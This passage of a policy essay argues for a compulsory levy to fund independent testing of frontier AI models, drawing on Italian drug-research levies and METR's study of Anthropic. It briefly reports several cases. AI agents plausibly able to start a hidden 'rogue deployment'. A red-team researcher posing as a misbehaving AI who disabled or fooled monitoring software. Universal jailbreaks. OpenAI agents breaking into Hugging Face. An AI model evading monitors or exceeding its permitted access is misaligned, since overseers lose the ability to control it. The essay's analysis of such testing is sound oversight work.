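METR announced its figure in August 2026. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports the Redwood grant, and Epoch AI's *Funders* page reports the Epoch AI grant. Epoch AI mostly measures models' general capabilities, so only some of its work concerns danger. The AI Security Institute reports its own yearly budget. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News) describes the government package that included the extra £120 million.

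METR says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given it access to models and free tokens, the units in which companies charge for using them. This resembles a drug company supplying free medicine for an independent trial. It's a smaller risk to independence than a fee, but if the companies stopped providing free tokens, METR would have to find the money to pay for them.

### Where the comparison with drug trials holds

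Like a drug company sponsoring a trial, an AI developer can choose which outsiders test its product and on what terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be expert and independent, which means holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially. AIFA imposes similar conditions on its researchers but doesn't sell the drugs they study, whereas Anthropic is choosing who tests its own models.

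Control over publication can change the message even if nobody falsifies anything. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97.

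The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but few readers would have guessed from it that the estimate was so close to two. Cochrane's reviewers found a similar gap between results and conclusions in company drug studies.

AI testing also has questions that nobody has much commercial reason to answer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on behavioural tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests. A better method would help every developer and the public, so the company that paid for it would get only part of the benefit, as with a trial of an off-patent drug. Developers also have little reason to fund a comparison that might show a rival has better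 safeguards.

The funding gap is probably smaller than in medicine. Hardly any company will pay to test a drug that it can't sell at a profit, but AI developers do pay for research on the dangers of their products. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that the company has always devoted a substantial fraction of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks. A levy would therefore be most useful for work that developers neglect or that the public would not trust them to do.

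### Where it breaks down

Researchers could prescribe perphenazine and Avastin to test them because both drugs were already on sale. Testers can study AI models in much the same way once they are released. But developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, and some of the most serious risks could begin during that period.

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, shows how much access that kind of research needs. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. Testing only the products on sale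 could not have supported these conclusions.

Some tests can only be done inside the company. A METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI to test whether the company's monitoring software would detect it. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, although the monitors would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes. A drug company can hinder an independent trial by withholding a matching placebo, but an AI developer can prevent a study like this one entirely by refusing access.

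Speed is another problem. The AI Security Institute found that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete without human direction was doubling about every eight months. AIFA's early rare disease projects took a median of 74 months from contract to publication, long enough for just over nine doublings. If a model could manage a one-hour task when a study began, its successors could manage a 600-hour task by the time the results appeared. Even an accurate study would then describe a model that hardly anyone still used.

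Choosing which study to fund could also take too long. AIFA took almost eleven months to pick the winners of its rare disease call. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future models. A test meant to inform that decision would have to begin almost immediately.

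Some findings from AI tests are also dangerous to publish, whereas a trial showing that a drug doesn't work can appear in full, apart from details that identify patients. The AI Security Institute looks for "universal jailbreaks", reliable ways to make a model ignore its safety rules. Finding one took several hours for the newest model it examined in 2025, compared with minutes for earlier models. The public should know that the weakness exists and roughly how hard it was to find, but publishing the method before the developer had fixed the weakness would help people misuse the model.

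Testers who hold AI companies' secrets become targets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, they systematically probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A hospital running a drug trial has to protect patients' records, but it rarely holds anything that a foreign government or criminal gang would want as much as an unreleased AI model. A testing fund would therefore have to spend part of its money on security.

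### What METR could see, and what it could publish

METR's largest study of a single company shows that money alone would not solve these problems. Between August and October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This question is broader than whether a model has a particular dangerous capability, but it is relevant because AI that helps build better AI brings dangerous capabilities sooner and leaves less time to prepare.

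Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

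METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not be surprising. Other ways of analysing the test scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

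Readers would want to see the evidence behind such a wide range, but METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", though METR could share its main conclusions freely. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also could not freely examine Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

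If a levy had given METR $5 million for this study, METR could have sent more people and bought its own tokens. But METR already took no money from Anthropic, and Anthropic would still have decided what METR could access and which evidence it could publish.

The study was still worth doing. In a companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the researchers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could publish that disagreement, while an investigator on a typical drug company contract might not have been able to. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

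Anthropic may have a good reason for the redactions, because keeping research methods secret protects the public if faster rivals make AI more dangerous. Secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider cannot tell which aim explains a particular redaction.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot restrain Anthropic because it has too few staff, they are too close to Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them.

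A levy could fix the first of these weaknesses by paying for more staff. Social ties are harder to deal with, because most people who know how to test advanced AI learned it in or near the industry. The AI Security Institute's technology chief used to lead a team at OpenAI, and its two top scientists have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. AIFA faces the same difficulty with doctors who gained their experience in company trials. A testing body could bar people from assessing a company they had recently worked for, or whose staff they lived with, but a stricter rule might leave it with nobody qualified. Only a government can grant a testing body authority that a company can't withdraw.

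### What a law would have to add

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines five principles for legislation on frontier AI, the most advanced models. The principles cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of AI progress.

The second and third principles matter most for a testing fund. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would have to test frontier models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could then block a model's release, or its training and internal use, if the danger to the public was unacceptable. Every frontier developer would also have to give evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls.

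Under such a law, a developer could not turn testers away and would have to take their findings seriously. Amodei had earlier compared METR's role to that of bank regulators. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank regulators are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. The November proposal partly answers that objection, since it would let the government impose a serious penalty by stopping a release.

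Licensed testers would still not be independent if each developer could choose its own tester and pay it directly. The testers would compete for business, and the most lenient might get the most work. Contract research organisations are in the same position with drug companies. A pooled fund could prevent this by assigning a tester to each model and paying for the tests.

The law would also need a rule on publication. Amodei wants companies to share key sensitive information with independent evaluators or regulators. Someone outside the company would then see it, but the public might not learn what it meant. A better rule would let the developer request redactions and require a public official to decide on them. The developer would have to say whether each passage was dangerous or merely valuable to competitors, and the published report would state how many passages the official had removed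 for each reason. The report would always include the overall conclusion. METR already works somewhat like this, except that the company makes the final decision.

Rules proposed by a leading developer invite suspicion. In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had drawn accusations of "regulatory capture", where an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Some supporters of regulation have a similar worry. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) rejects Trump's view that AI needs no regulation but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

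Parts of the November plan are hard to reconcile with this accusation, which is easy to make against any company that asks for rules. A leading developer trying to protect its position would not obviously ask for a government power to block its own models. But mandatory testing could well hurt small competitors more than large ones. If a full set of tests cost $2 million, testing one model would take 10% of revenue for a developer with $20 million a year and 0.01% for one with $20 billion.

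A levy has an advantage here over making each company buy its own tests. At a rate of 0.2%, the small developer would pay $40,000 and the large one $40 million, whatever their tests cost. The large developer would no longer benefit from a rule that burdened its rivals. It could still try to influence which tests the law required, so the people who write the standards should not depend on the industry for their careers or their budget.

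Congress may not pass any of this soon. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation they passed.

### How large would the levy have to be?

The AI Security Institute's £66 million a year is a reasonable guide to what a serious testing body costs. At the exchange rate of October 2026, that is about $89 million. The rate needed to raise it depends on how much revenue the law covers:

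| Combined revenue of the developers covered | Levy rate needed to raise $89 million |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.89% |
| $50 billion | 0.18% |
| $100 billion | 0.09% |
| $200 billion | 0.04% |

These revenue figures are illustrative, but even at the lowest, the levy rate is below the 1.5% to 2% that Spain charges on drug sales. At Spain's top rate, developers with $50 billion in revenue would pay $1 billion a year, enough to fund eleven such institutes.

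The institute's budget may understate the cost of independent testing. The institute has priority access to publicly funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion, and a levy-funded body without that access would have to rent computing. It would also have to buy tokens if it refused free ones from developers. But the £66 million pays for much besides capability tests, including research on making AI safer. If the true cost were twice as high, developers with $50 billion in revenue would still pay only 0.36%.

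A levy set at a fixed percentage of revenue would cause trouble in an industry that grows this fast. The revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* A rate that raised $89 million from 2024 revenue would have raised about $418 million a year later. No testing body could hire good people that quickly, and much of the money would probably sit unused, as has happened in Italy. A sudden fall in revenue would be worse, because the levy would raise less while the tests were still needed.

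It would be simpler for the legislature to set the budget and divide the cost among developers in proportion to their revenue. If two companies together had 70% of the revenue, they would pay about $62 million of the $89 million. They would pay more only if the budget or their share of the revenue grew.

A levy on revenue would collect nothing from a new company that trained a very dangerous model before it had sold anything. A levy on the computing power used in training would cover that company and match the amount of testing needed more closely. But the government would have to rely on developers' own records, much as AIFA relies on drug companies to declare what they spend on promotion. A levy on revenue, with a minimum payment from anyone training a model above a certain size, would probably be good enough.

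The bigger difference from Italy is that a few companies would supply most of the money, whereas no single drug company matters much to AIFA's income. If a developer with 40% of the revenue moved abroad or challenged its bill in court, the testing body could lose about $35 million a year. A government that feared this might treat the developer gently. To prevent any company from threatening the tests by refusing to pay, the fund would need a reserve of perhaps a year's spending and a promise from the state to cover any shortfall.

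### Would taxes or donations work better?

There is a strong case for funding the tests from general taxation, since the sums are small for a national government. Britain already funds its AI Security Institute this way, so the institute did not have to wait for a new levy to be designed. Its funding doesn't fall when the industry shrinks, and no developer can complain of having to pay for tests that could be used against it. A government body can also work with the intelligence services and handle secrets that a charity should not hold.

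But public money doesn't guarantee access. The institute attributes its privileged view of companies' methods to working closely with them, and a tester that depends on companies' goodwill may hesitate to embarrass them. Its budget also competes with other government spending. The extra £120 million came after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing, and a few years without such incidents could make the spending look less urgent.

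It is also fairer to charge AI developers for the tests than to charge taxpayers, because the developers create the risk and earn the profit. Drug companies can object to a levy on the grounds that a health service buys the medicines and needs the comparisons for its own decisions, but AI developers can't make the same argument, because many of the people whom a cyberattack or an epidemic might harm will never have been their customers.

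Britain already takes some support from AI companies, but in a less satisfactory way than through a levy. The government will spend £100 million on a new AI biosecurity laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). These resources may be mostly computing time or access to models rather than cash. The two companies could still supply two-thirds of the support for a public laboratory that studies a danger their own products might increase. They are presumably free to give less next time. A compulsory levy would raise the same support without making the government feel obliged to the companies.

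Donations have been faster than either a levy or government funding. METR raised $71 million in six months, not far short of the AI Security Institute's annual budget, without a new law. Donors can back an unusual idea quickly and drop it if it fails. AIFA went seven years between general calls for proposals, even though it had a guaranteed income and a legal duty to promote research.

The weakness of philanthropy is that the next donations are likely to come from AI fortunes. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, expects new AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. As Stan observes, independent scrutiny of AI would then depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny. Donors whose wealth was mostly in those companies' shares would lose money if a test led a government to block an important model. Many would probably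 support the test anyway, but the public would have to trust them to do so.

A levy also makes testing depend on the industry's fortunes, but less so. Share prices can halve in a few months while revenue keeps growing, and a company that dislikes a report can't refuse to pay what it legally owes, whereas a donor can withdraw a gift. Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If more such investigations will be needed, it seems unwise for them to depend on one foundation's continued interest.

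The best arrangement would probably combine taxes, a levy on developers, and donations. Taxes could pay for the testing body's core staff and secret work, and the levy could pay for the tests themselves. Donations could fund critics of the whole system, who shouldn't take money from either the government or the developers.

### Which parts of the Italian design to keep

The feature of the pharmaceutical levies most worth copying is that they are compulsory. METR can study Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, and a developer with something to hide could decline. A company that must pay whether or not it is tested at least has no financial reason to avoid the tests.

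Pooling would protect AI testers less than it protects researchers in Italy, because a developer with 40% of the industry's revenue would in effect pay 40% of the cost of testing its own model. But pooling would still serve most of its purpose, since the developer would owe the same amount whether its model passed or failed and could not reward a friendly tester with another contract.

The third feature to keep is that someone other than the company commissions the work. A public body should choose the tester for each model, perhaps by rotating among several qualified groups so that none gets too close to one developer. This body should be separate from the agency that decides whether to block a release. An agency that had approved a model might be reluctant to fund a test that could prove the approval wrong, as AIFA might be with a drug it had approved.

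Italy's periodic calls for proposals would be much too slow for testing AI models. A developer can't be expected to hold back a model for a year while a commission scores proposals, and releasing the model before testing it would be dangerous. Amodei describes political institutions more generally as slow to keep up with AI (Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*). The testing body would need permanent staff, or contracts signed in advance with outside groups, so that work could start within days of a model being ready. Spain's research institute, which runs on a regular schedule, would be a better example to follow than AIFA.

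Competitive calls would still suit the research that Cotra thinks is missing. Working out how to measure whether an AI system would resist human control may take years, and it benefits from many teams trying different approaches. The fund could reserve, say, a fifth of its $89 million budget (about $18 million) for such work. The law should set an annual date for the call and a deadline for announcing the winners. Researchers would have to publish their methods unless an official agreed that doing so was dangerous.

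Access and disclosure would need new rules, since the Italian levy was designed for products that any doctor can prescribe. If a legislature had time to pass only one measure, a right of access would be more useful than a levy, because METR and the AI Security Institute already have money and staff and could use that right as soon as it took effect.
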